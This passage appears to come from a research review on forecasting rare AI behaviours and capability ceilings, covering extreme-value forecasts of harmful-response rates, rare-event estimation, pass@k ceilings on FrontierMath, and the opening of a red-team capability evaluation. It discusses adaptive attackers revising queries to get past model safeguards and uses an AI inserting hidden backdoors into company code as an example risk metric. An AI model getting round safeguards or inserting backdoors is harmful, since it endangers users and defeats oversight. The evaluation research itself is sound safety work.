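The tail may also change shape beyond the measured range. If the scores have an upper limit, the true curve levels off and the line overestimates the risk. If very high scores are more common than a Gumbel distribution allows, the line underestimates it. A small group of unusually effective queries can also cause an underestimate. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an approach that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment with 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues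 acknowledge that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They propose checking the fit of all three types of extreme-value distribution and adding uncertainty estimates, which their forecasts lack.

The third assumption is that nobody searches adaptively. The queries in the experiments are independent draws, but a real attacker can read a refusal and revise the next query. In the illustrative table, the forecast for 1,000 queries is 0.01%. An attacker whose revisions find a one-in-a-million query within 1,000 tries would raise that probability to 6.5%, 650 times the forecast. An attacker might also find a query that the original source would practically never produce, and no point on the line applies to such a query. Other researchers have reported that the success of attacks on safeguards also rises in a regular pattern with the number of tries.

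Testers can search for bad queries themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that they may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. They suggest weighing search results alongside predictions from small tests, since the two rest on different assumptions.

### Measuring small probabilities directly

Another line of research tries to estimate a rare event's probability without waiting for the event to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. They define a precise distribution of random inputs and ask how often a model's most probable next token is a particular one. Only the inputs are random, because their model always gives the same output for the same input. In Jones and colleagues' setting, both the query and the response vary.

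Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then weights each occurrence to correct for the change. If the change makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence on that input counts as 1/1,000. In activation extrapolation, the evaluator fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce the event. This resembles Jones and colleagues' tail fit, but it uses the model's internal values and does not require an example of the event.

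The tests covered probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000, on very small models with one, two or four layers. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while Wu and Hilton obtained the true values from about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from internal values, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because finding even one input that triggers the event can be infeasible.

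Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the comparison relied on a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. When they repeated the tests, the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. Of the remaining methods, their own new one usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Wu and Hilton's main activation method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates counted for much more.

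More recent work applies importance sampling to the responses to a single query, as Jones and colleagues had suggested. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the results. They matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the model's weights. For some events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods require access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and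 repeatedly shifts effort to partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the event.

These methods could replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' forecasts with estimates of how often a query produces any harmful answer. The evaluator would still have to extrapolate from tested queries to untested ones. Angell and colleagues did this without fitting a tail. They estimated the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the share of test queries at or below τ. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the rest, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries were probably variants of requests already in the test. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest value in the test, so predicting a query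 worse than any tested still requires an assumption about the tail.

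## The case that curves level off at a usable ceiling

The power law for repeated attempts has a ceiling of 100%, so an evaluator who trusts it will predict that the model eventually solves every task. Some measured curves bend away from the power law much earlier. If they bend because the model has practically no chance on the remaining tasks, an evaluator could estimate the ceiling from a few dozen attempts and treat it as a limit on headroom.

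### Thirty-two attempts at FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) is the clearest worked example. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which take a specialist hours or days. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to guess one even in many attempts. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the three lower difficulty tiers, with ten times the usual token budget.

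| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Share | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gains shrink faster than the power law predicts. Brown and colleagues' formula, fitted to pass through the first and last results, gives a gain of 3.3 points for the final doubling, more than twice the measured gain. Epoch AI guessed that the score would level off below 50% with further attempts.

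To check this, Epoch AI drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved in any of its runs, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that many of the 125 were nearly solvable, but the sample could have missed a smaller number. If GPT-5 could have solved 30 of them with 100 more attempts each, a random ten would have included at least one of those 30 about 94% of the time. If it could have solved only 12, that chance drops to 65%, and solving 12 more problems would add four percentage points to the score. The sample also excluded the 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but another model had solved, which is where one would first look for new successes.

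### Three ceilings from the same gains

The estimated ceiling depends on what we assume about later gains. The measured gains fell by about one point per doubling, and Epoch AI extended that pattern. They also fell by a roughly constant ratio, each averaging 0.73 of the one before. A cautious evaluator might assume that the gains stop shrinking.

| Assumption about further doublings | Next gains | Ceiling |
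|---|---|---|
| Each gain is one point smaller | 0.5, then nothing | about 47% |
| Each gain is 0.73 of the last | 1.1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on | about 50% |
| Each gain stays at 1.5 points | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and so on | none short of 100% |

Under the third assumption, GPT-5 would need 36 more doublings to solve everything, or about two trillion attempts per problem. The three assumptions give much closer predictions for numbers of attempts that someone might actually run. At 1,024 attempts, they predict 47%, 49% and 54%. An evaluator could therefore make a useful forecast five doublings ahead without knowing whether a true ceiling exists.

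However, the last gain of 1.5 points came from only four problems. With two more successes it would have been 2.2 points, slightly larger than the gain before it, and the gains would no longer have shrunk steadily. Epoch AI acknowledges that the curve might instead keep rising very slowly without limit.

### How 57% became 70%

Epoch AI also pooled all 127 of its FrontierMath runs, which used models from several developers. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that no other model solved. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other system solved.

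Epoch AI built its estimate for the whole pool from three parts:

- 57 points for the problems already solved.
- About 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5 accounts for roughly half a point. ChatGPT Agent's gains per doubling had been 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points, and continuing to 3, 2 and 1 adds 6 more.
- 6 points for further runs of all the other models. Epoch AI had no good curve for these and assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent.

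The total is 70%. Epoch AI assumed that none of the new successes would overlap, which raises the total. It is lowered by the assumption of a fixed one-point decline, which matters far more here than it did for GPT-5. ChatGPT Agent's gains also fit a constant ratio of about 0.83, which would add 20 points instead of 6. Making that change in both the second and third parts of the sum raises the total to about 97%, so the pooled data do not establish a ceiling of 70%.

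The pooled figure is not the headroom of any one model either, since more work on GPT-5 alone would not automatically give it ChatGPT Agent's successes. Mistakes in the benchmark may also have caused part of the flattening by making some problems impossible to solve. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% of the benchmark out of reach for the models of the time. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in these tiers and removed five more, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

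### Formulas with a ceiling

Instead of extending the gains by hand, an evaluator can fit a formula in which the ceiling is one of the constants. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, use an exponential approach to the ceiling:

F(N) = F_max·(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here F(N) is the score after N attempts, F_max is the ceiling and p is the chance of success per attempt. The next attempt adds F_max·p·(1 − p)^N. Wang and colleagues say that the plateau begins when this gain falls below a threshold ε, which the evaluator chooses according to what an extra attempt costs. That happens at

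N* = ln(ε/(F_max·p)) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. With a ceiling of 50%, a p of 20% and a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, the plateau begins at 21 attempts. The same formula covers serial effort if every round of rethinking has the same chance of correcting a wrong answer and the model never abandons a right one.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every task the model can solve, which Wang and colleagues describe as a simplification. This assumption fails badly on FrontierMath. GPT-5's scores at one and two attempts imply a ceiling of 36%, but its measured score at four attempts was already higher. The easiest problems run out quickly, so the gains slow early and the formula puts the ceiling too low. Wang and colleagues also concede that F_max is hard to determine, and suggest estimating it with a very large number of attempts. An evaluator who can run that many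 has little need for the forecast.

A ceiling is more plausible in the parallel experiments, which used a majority vote over the model's answers. As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the model's most common answer, so more votes won't help on problems where that answer is wrong.

The other common choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effort:

F(N) = L / (1 + (m/N)^s)

L is the ceiling, m is the effort at which the score reaches half of L, and s sets the steepness. The formula assumes that the scores follow a symmetrical S on a logarithmic effort axis. At high effort, each doubling shrinks the remaining gap to L by a constant factor. The formula can therefore fit a set of tasks that vary widely in difficulty, including some the model never solves. Researchers fit similar curves to scores plotted against the compute used for reinforcement training.

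A logistic curve with a ceiling of 48% passes within about 0.2 percentage points of all six GPT-5 results. This is the best evidence in Epoch AI's data that a ceiling can be estimated from the results, although a formula with three adjustable constants should closely fit six points on a smooth curve. The estimate is also easier because GPT-5 was past the curve's midpoint on its first attempt. In the lower half, the curve is still getting steeper, and very different ceilings could fit data from that half alone about equally well.

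A third way to find the plateau uses no formula. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) raises the budget in steps and calculates a lower confidence bound for each gain. The plateau starts at the budget reached by the last step whose bound is above zero. A small test can't distinguish a modest gain from chance, so with one this method tends to place the plateau too early. A fixed slope threshold is less sensitive to test size. For longer runs, McFadyen and colleagues consider growth weak below one point per tenfold increase in effort. GPT-5's last doubling corresponds to about five points per tenfold increase, so its curve had slowed a great deal but was not yet flat.

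### Sampling as a limit on what training can add

A ceiling for repeated attempts would be more useful if it also limited other kinds of elicitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it limits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. They compared trained models with their starting points, which for mathematics were base models that had only been pre-trained.

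In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better in a single attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the AIME24 competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no fundamentally new ones.

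If they are right, an evaluator can bound the effect of this training without running it, by using the base model's pass@256 as an approximate upper limit on the trained model's pass@1. The limit would be loose, since all six training algorithms they compared ended more than 40 points below it.

Yue and colleagues restrict the boundary in two ways. It exists only for a realistic number of attempts, since any model would succeed eventually. It also does not apply to distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A distilled model scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve, so the boundary can't be relied on when someone can obtain such solutions.

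Testing only the trained model can also lead an evaluator to set the ceiling too low. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on mathematics with a standard method. Given 256 attempts at each problem in OlympiadBench, the trained model solved 68.7% of the problems, while its base model solved 78.5%. An evaluator who took the trained model's score as the ceiling would have underestimated what the model could do before training by about ten points.

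### Lucky guesses and hidden gains

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, training improved the results at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning on the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing may explain some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

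Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 usually falls, but argue that the fall hides real gains. In the usual training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem per step. A model that succeeds one time in eight already has a pass@256 of practically 100%, so further training on that problem can't raise the score. But it can make the model's answers less varied, which reduces its success on other problems. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

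A model can easily fail 256 times on a problem that it has a small chance of solving, so a better test is whether training can raise the number of problems solved. Chen, Zheng and colleagues designed a method that concentrates on problems with no observed successes, and it matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four of their tests. The improvement was 0.4 points or less on three tests and ten points on the fourth, AIME 2025, where ten points is three of the 30 problems. On the larger tests, the base model's pass@256 was a very good estimate of the best result that any of their methods achieved.

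Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains the losses in a way that fits both accounts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. Training then has no success to reinforce, while updates from other problems may make the rare solution too unlikely to find. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on such problems and reports better results than ordinary training, both with one attempt and with many. He tested one model with seven billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

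Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the drop in pass@32 to fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different points. On GSM8K, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when they applied it directly to the base model. Pass@32 fell only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics and still saw the curves cross. Some of those crossings came only at hundreds of attempts, beyond the range Bansal and colleagues measured.

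### When training goes past the plateau

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to this case. The researchers invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it. On one family of problems, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After 12,800 failures, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed steeply, and the final model solved the whole family.

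Before training, the pass@k curve was flat at zero, and an evaluator would have had no reason to expect anything higher. The task was artificial, and partial credit gave the training more information than pass/fail grading would have. Still, the training was stronger elicitation of the same model, and it moved the apparent ceiling from 0% to 100%.

A plateau in training can also be caused by the training method rather than the model's limits. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that an earlier project, ProRL, had trained for 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem brought no improvement and eventually made the model worse, but with 512 attempts per problem its mathematics scores rose again. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 to 32 attempts, which helped slightly but did not stop the base model from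 overtaking the trained one. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

Training can pass the sampled ceiling partly because errors compound over long solutions. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of a complete solution is 1 in 1,024, so 256 attempts will all fail 78% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in 35% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in much this way, by improving the model at simple subtasks until it can chain them together.

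This would explain why the results differ between tasks. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of the length covered in pre-training. It did raise pass@128 on longer problems when the training tasks were just beyond the model's existing range.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring the separate skills alongside pass@k. If a model can perform every step but never produces a complete solution, training it to combine the steps may raise the plateau. In Qu's experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning alone could fail here, but it began to work after the model was trained on a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills. If the model also fails at the steps, the plateau is more likely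 to hold until it learns the missing skills. Qu warns that this diagnosis is also uncertain, since a model may fail a test of a single skill only because the test presents it in an unfamiliar way.

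## The case that a measured curve does not fix its own continuation

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It has an 88% chance of failing all of its first 132 attempts, but a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000. GPT-5 failed all 132 attempts at each of the ten unsolved FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI checked. If its chance of solving each problem were 0.1% per attempt, that result would still occur 27% of the time, yet 1,000 attempts at each would solve about six of them.

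### What a run of failures can establish

A model that cannot solve a problem will always fail 132 attempts in a row, and a model that solves it on average once in 1,000 attempts will do so 88% of the time. The failures are therefore only weak evidence that the problem is impossible for the model. An evaluator who initially thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability of the first only to 53%.

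Kaur (2026) makes the same calculation for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 is 77% as likely to give no harmful answers to 520 prompts as a model with half that rate. As harmful answers become rarer, this ratio approaches 100%, and an evaluator learns less from seeing none.

A run of failures can still put an upper limit on the success chance. To support the claim that it is below ε at the 95% level, an evaluator needs

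n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

consecutive failures, rounded up, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). This is roughly 3/ε. The 132 failures therefore support a limit of about 2.2%, and a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995. No number of failures supports a limit of zero.

It is easy to mistake a problem that a model rarely solves for one it cannot solve. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems in five separate runs. They then applied a published selection rule that discards any problem labelled "no reward" in at least one run, which removed 218 hard problems. In a later test with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of these at least once. The label also varied between runs, and only 64 of the 218 problems received it in all five.

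### What the counts contain

The forecasting methods for repeated attempts combine the results on all tasks to estimate the distribution of success chances, which determines the whole curve. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026), a September preprint, proves that combining tasks does not generally solve the problem.

They assume that each task has a fixed success chance p, that attempts are independent, and that the tasks come at random from a larger population. An evaluator makes n attempts at each task and counts the successes. Suppose the test has so many tasks that luck no longer matters, so the evaluator knows exactly what share of tasks produces each count from 0 to n. The share with c successes is the average, over all tasks, of

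C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c)

When expanded, this expression contains no power of p higher than p^n. The evaluator can therefore use the shares to calculate the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, which are the first n moments of p. The counts contain no other information about the distribution.

The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains powers up to p^k, so calculating it requires the first k moments of p. The evaluator has all of these if k is no larger than n. For larger k, the moments above the nth are missing, and the known moments usually only narrow them to a range.

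*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves the weaker result that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when k exceeds n. An evaluator might accept a small bias, so that result alone does not rule out a good forecast. Singh and Singh show that two different distributions can produce exactly the same counts, in which case no analysis of the counts can distinguish them.

### Same results, different continuations

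One of their examples starts from a test whose success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). They compare it with a test whose tasks have only a limited number of different chances, p₁, p₂ and so on, in shares w₁, w₂ and so on. A standard method for replacing an integral with a short sum, called Gauss–Legendre quadrature, supplies chances and shares for which

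Σ wᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^k = 1/(k + 1) for every k up to n

Both tests then produce the same counts. Beyond n, the evenly spread test's failure rate continues to follow 1/(k + 1), while the other's eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by its smallest pᵢ.

With three attempts per task, a test whose tasks have only two different success rates can produce the same results as the other test. Half of its tasks have a 21.1% chance of success on each attempt, and half have a 78.9% chance. In both tests, a quarter of the tasks produce no successes, a quarter produce one, a quarter two and a quarter three.

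| Attempts (k) | Failure rate, chances spread evenly | Failure rate, half at 21.1% and half at 78.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | practically 0% |

Even a million tasks with three attempts each would not distinguish the two tests, because in both, each number of successes from zero to three occurs a quarter of the time. More attempts per task would help. After ten attempts, the model has failed to solve 9.1% of the tasks in one test and 4.7% in the other, a difference that could be detected with a few hundred tasks.

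With 64 attempts per task, the ambiguity appears later. If the true chances of success are spread evenly, the counts are compatible with failure rates from 0.091% to 0.111% at 1,000 attempts, according to Singh and Singh. The true rate is 0.100%, so that range would be precise enough for most purposes. By 10,000 attempts, however, the even spread has a failure rate of one in 10,000, while a distribution with 33 different chances that matches the same counts has a rate of about one in 100 million.

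Real tasks are unlikely to have exactly 33 different success chances, but Singh and Singh show that a measured curve does not fix its continuation even when the distribution of success chances is smooth. Two smooth distributions can have the same counts at 64 attempts and the same power-law exponent, while their failure rates at large k differ by a factor of five. The exponent can also differ. In one pair, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/k² for one distribution and as 1/k for the other.

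The second pair is less troubling for forecasts that extrapolate only moderately. With 64 attempts per task and the largest difference that Singh and Singh's proof allows, the two failure rates are within 1% of each other at 1,000 attempts. One rate doesn't reach twice the other until about 12,000 attempts.

### An older result about coins

Statisticians had already found the same limit in a more general setting. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) study how well one can recover the distribution of biases among a large number of coins, each flipped t times. They also note that t flips per coin give no information beyond the distribution's first t moments. They measure error as the average distance the estimated biases would have to shift to match the true ones. For any method and any number of coins, the average error exceeds 1/(4t) for some distribution.

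With 100 flips per coin, this minimum error is 0.25 percentage points. An error of that size hardly affects pass@1 but can greatly affect pass@1,000, which depends on whether the model's chance of solving each of the hardest tasks is 0.2% or zero.

Tian and colleagues also show that evaluators can gain by combining tasks. When each coin is estimated separately, the error shrinks only as 1/√t. Their method uses all the coins together, and with enough coins its error shrinks as 1/t. Pooling therefore recovers much more of the distribution than separate estimates do, although it cannot recover the missing moments.

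### How wide the range is on real tests

To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used the public data from Brown and colleagues' experiments, which contain 10,000 attempts per task. They treated each task's observed success rate as its true chance of success. They calculated the success counts an evaluator would get from 16 or 64 attempts per task with an unlimited supply of tasks, and found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with those counts.

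| Model and test | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

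With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate is between 1.5 and over 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and test. A larger ratio does not always mean a less certain forecast. The ratio is over 2,600 for the larger model on MATH, but that model would solve at least 92% of the problems and possibly almost all of them. On CodeContests, where the ratio is 1.5, the model could solve anywhere from 22% to 50%. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will pass a capability threshold has more reason to worry about the CodeContests range.

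Singh and Singh chose these four cases deliberately, so they do not show how wide the range usually is. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks. Singh and Singh give a simple method that includes it. Let a and b be the ends of a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks that remain unsolved after n attempts. The failure rate after k attempts then lies, with at least the same confidence, between

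a^(k/n) and b

The lower end of the interval is the result if all tasks are equally hard, and the upper end is the result if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. In simulated tests with 16 attempts per task and the same number of tasks as the real tests, the typical interval ran from almost 0% to 90% for CodeContests and from almost 0% to 42% for the smaller model on MATH.

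These intervals are wide partly because the method uses only the number of unsolved tasks and ignores how often the model solved the others. A method that used all the counts would give narrower intervals, but Singh and Singh have not implemented one. More tasks would also narrow the intervals, but only down to the range of values that the counts cannot rule out.

### When the range nearly closes

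In some cases, a few attempts per task determine the whole curve. Tian and colleagues give the example of flipping each of many coins twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once on each side, practically all the coins must be fair. Any variation in their biases would have produced more matching pairs. An evaluator who saw the same pattern in two attempts per task could calculate pass@k for any k.

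The GSM8K range narrows to almost nothing for a related reason. All the failure remaining at 1,000 attempts comes from one task, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other task in more than 20% of attempts. The model almost never fails tasks that easy 64 times in a row, so an evaluator with enough tasks could attribute nearly all of the very low success counts to the hard one and work out both its frequency and its success chance. The range had already narrowed sharply at 32 attempts. On MATH, the remaining failure is spread over several tasks with different success chances, and the width of the range stays at about 3% of its lower end.

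Tasks with a success chance of between about 1/k and 1/n per attempt are the most likely to make the curve's continuation uncertain, because they rarely succeed within n attempts but often do within k. The share of failure due to such tasks does not reliably indicate how wide the range of possible continuations is. On GSM8K, that share is 100%, but the range is almost a single point.

Singh and Singh tested this indicator with an artificial set of 128 tasks. They kept the nine hardest tasks the same and changed only the success chances of the other 119, which were all at least 20%. With 16 attempts per task, the width of the range at 1,000 attempts, relative to its lower end, varied 28-fold. With 64 attempts per task, it varied by a factor of over 10^16. The easy tasks affect the width because the same n moments have to describe both the easy and the hard tasks. An evaluator therefore has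 to calculate the range from the counts for all the tasks, not just the hard ones.

The CodeContests result also depends on how one treats tasks with no successes. The model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 tasks, and the table lists their chance of success per attempt as exactly zero. The standard Jeffreys adjustment instead adds half a success and half a failure to each task's record. This gives each of the 87 tasks a chance of about 0.005% and lowers the failure rate at 1,000 attempts from 71.3% to 67.8%. Ten thousand attempts per task are too few to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

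### What a fitted model adds

An evaluator can choose one value from the range by assuming a shape for the distribution. The Beta-Binomial method does this with two constants, which determine all the missing moments. Singh and Singh fitted it to the counts from 64 attempts, using the Jeffreys adjustment, and compared its forecasts with failure rates calculated from the full records.

| Model and test | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts, with 95% interval | Beta-Binomial forecast |
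|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate is at least 85 times lower than the bottom of the interval. A Beta distribution fitted to a test of mostly easy tasks puts almost no probability near zero, so it misses a single very hard task. The error in pass@1,000 is small (a forecast of 99.999% against a true figure of about 99.8%), but it would be serious if the one remaining task were the dangerous one. In the other three cases, the forecast underestimated the model by about one to four percentage points.

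These comparisons do not directly test Kazdan and colleagues' full method, because Singh and Singh gave every task the same number of attempts. Concentrating attempts on the hard tasks may improve a forecast, but Singh and Singh point out that it does not by itself determine the curve at large k.

Supporters of fitted models can reply that real tests need not resemble the worst cases the mathematics allows, and that the Beta-Binomial forecasts were accurate on held-out attempts. Singh and Singh accept this and object only to treating a forecast as established by the counts alone. Held-out attempts can support the assumed shape only over the range they cover.

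A more flexible statistical model can remove some errors. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compare several assumed distributions on programming tests. They find that adding a group of tasks with no chance of success is particularly informative when many tasks have a chance near zero. The size of that group is still partly an assumption, since no practical test could distinguish a task with no chance of success from one with a chance of one in a million.

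### Forecasting without an assumed shape

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story of the naturalist Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. The statisticians Good and Toulmin later showed how to predict the number of new species in another two years by alternately adding and subtracting these numbers:

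118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75

An uncaught species corresponds to an unsolved task, and trapping time to the number of attempts. The formula requires no assumptions about how common each species is. It works well for up to twice the original effort, but beyond that its errors can grow very quickly.

Orlitsky and colleagues extended the method to larger multiples of the original sample. The largest multiple it can reach grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and they prove that no method can do substantially better for every possible distribution. Their forecasts are approximate, so they do not contradict Singh and Singh's result. But going from 16 attempts per task to 1,000 multiplies the effort by more than 60, and an evaluator who wants to forecast that far will usually need to assume a shape for the curve.

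### Reporting measurements and forecasts separately

Singh and Singh propose that evaluators separate three kinds of result:

- Direct estimates cover values of k up to the number of attempts per task. The evaluator also records the prompt, the limits on each run, the grading method and the rest of the test setup, because changing any of these can change the success chances.
- The compatible range covers larger values of k. It contains every failure rate that the counts allow without an assumed shape, and with a limited number of tasks it should include the uncertainty from sampling them.
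- Model-based forecasts depend on a stated assumption about the distribution. The evaluator reports how well the same model predicted held-out attempts.

For the smaller Llama model on MATH with 64 attempts per task, such a report could give a direct pass@16 of 66.9%, a range of 93.2% to 93.4% for pass@1,000, and a Beta-Binomial forecast of 91.3%. The forecast used the adjusted success rates and the range used the unadjusted ones, but the adjustment is too small to explain why the forecast falls below the range. The evaluator would learn that the Beta distribution does not quite fit these tasks without having to run the other 936 attempts per task.

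## The case for stronger testing in place of a projection

The forecasts described so far assume that any extra effort will be of the same kind as the measured effort, but other people can change the method. Sun and colleagues changed how they rewarded a small model in training, and it then solved a family of problems on which all its earlier attempts had failed. Some researchers conclude that a ceiling depends on the elicitation method as much as on the model. They recommend that evaluators use the strongest method they can and then add a safety margin for whatever the test missed.

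### When a test result can be an upper bound

Redwood Research sets a capability evaluation an ambitious goal: a number that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluation has four steps:

1. Choose a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into company code per month.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains its easier parts.
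3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task.
4. Use the result to estimate a limit on the risk metric.

In the third step, the evaluator replaces the people or the model that could cause harm with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in fails, the original should fail too.

For human misuse, a red team of testers stands in for the attacker. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all would-be lone terrorists. The contractors are less capable than the whole open-source community, but they can read the same published methods as the terrorists, so they should remain more capable than the terrorists.

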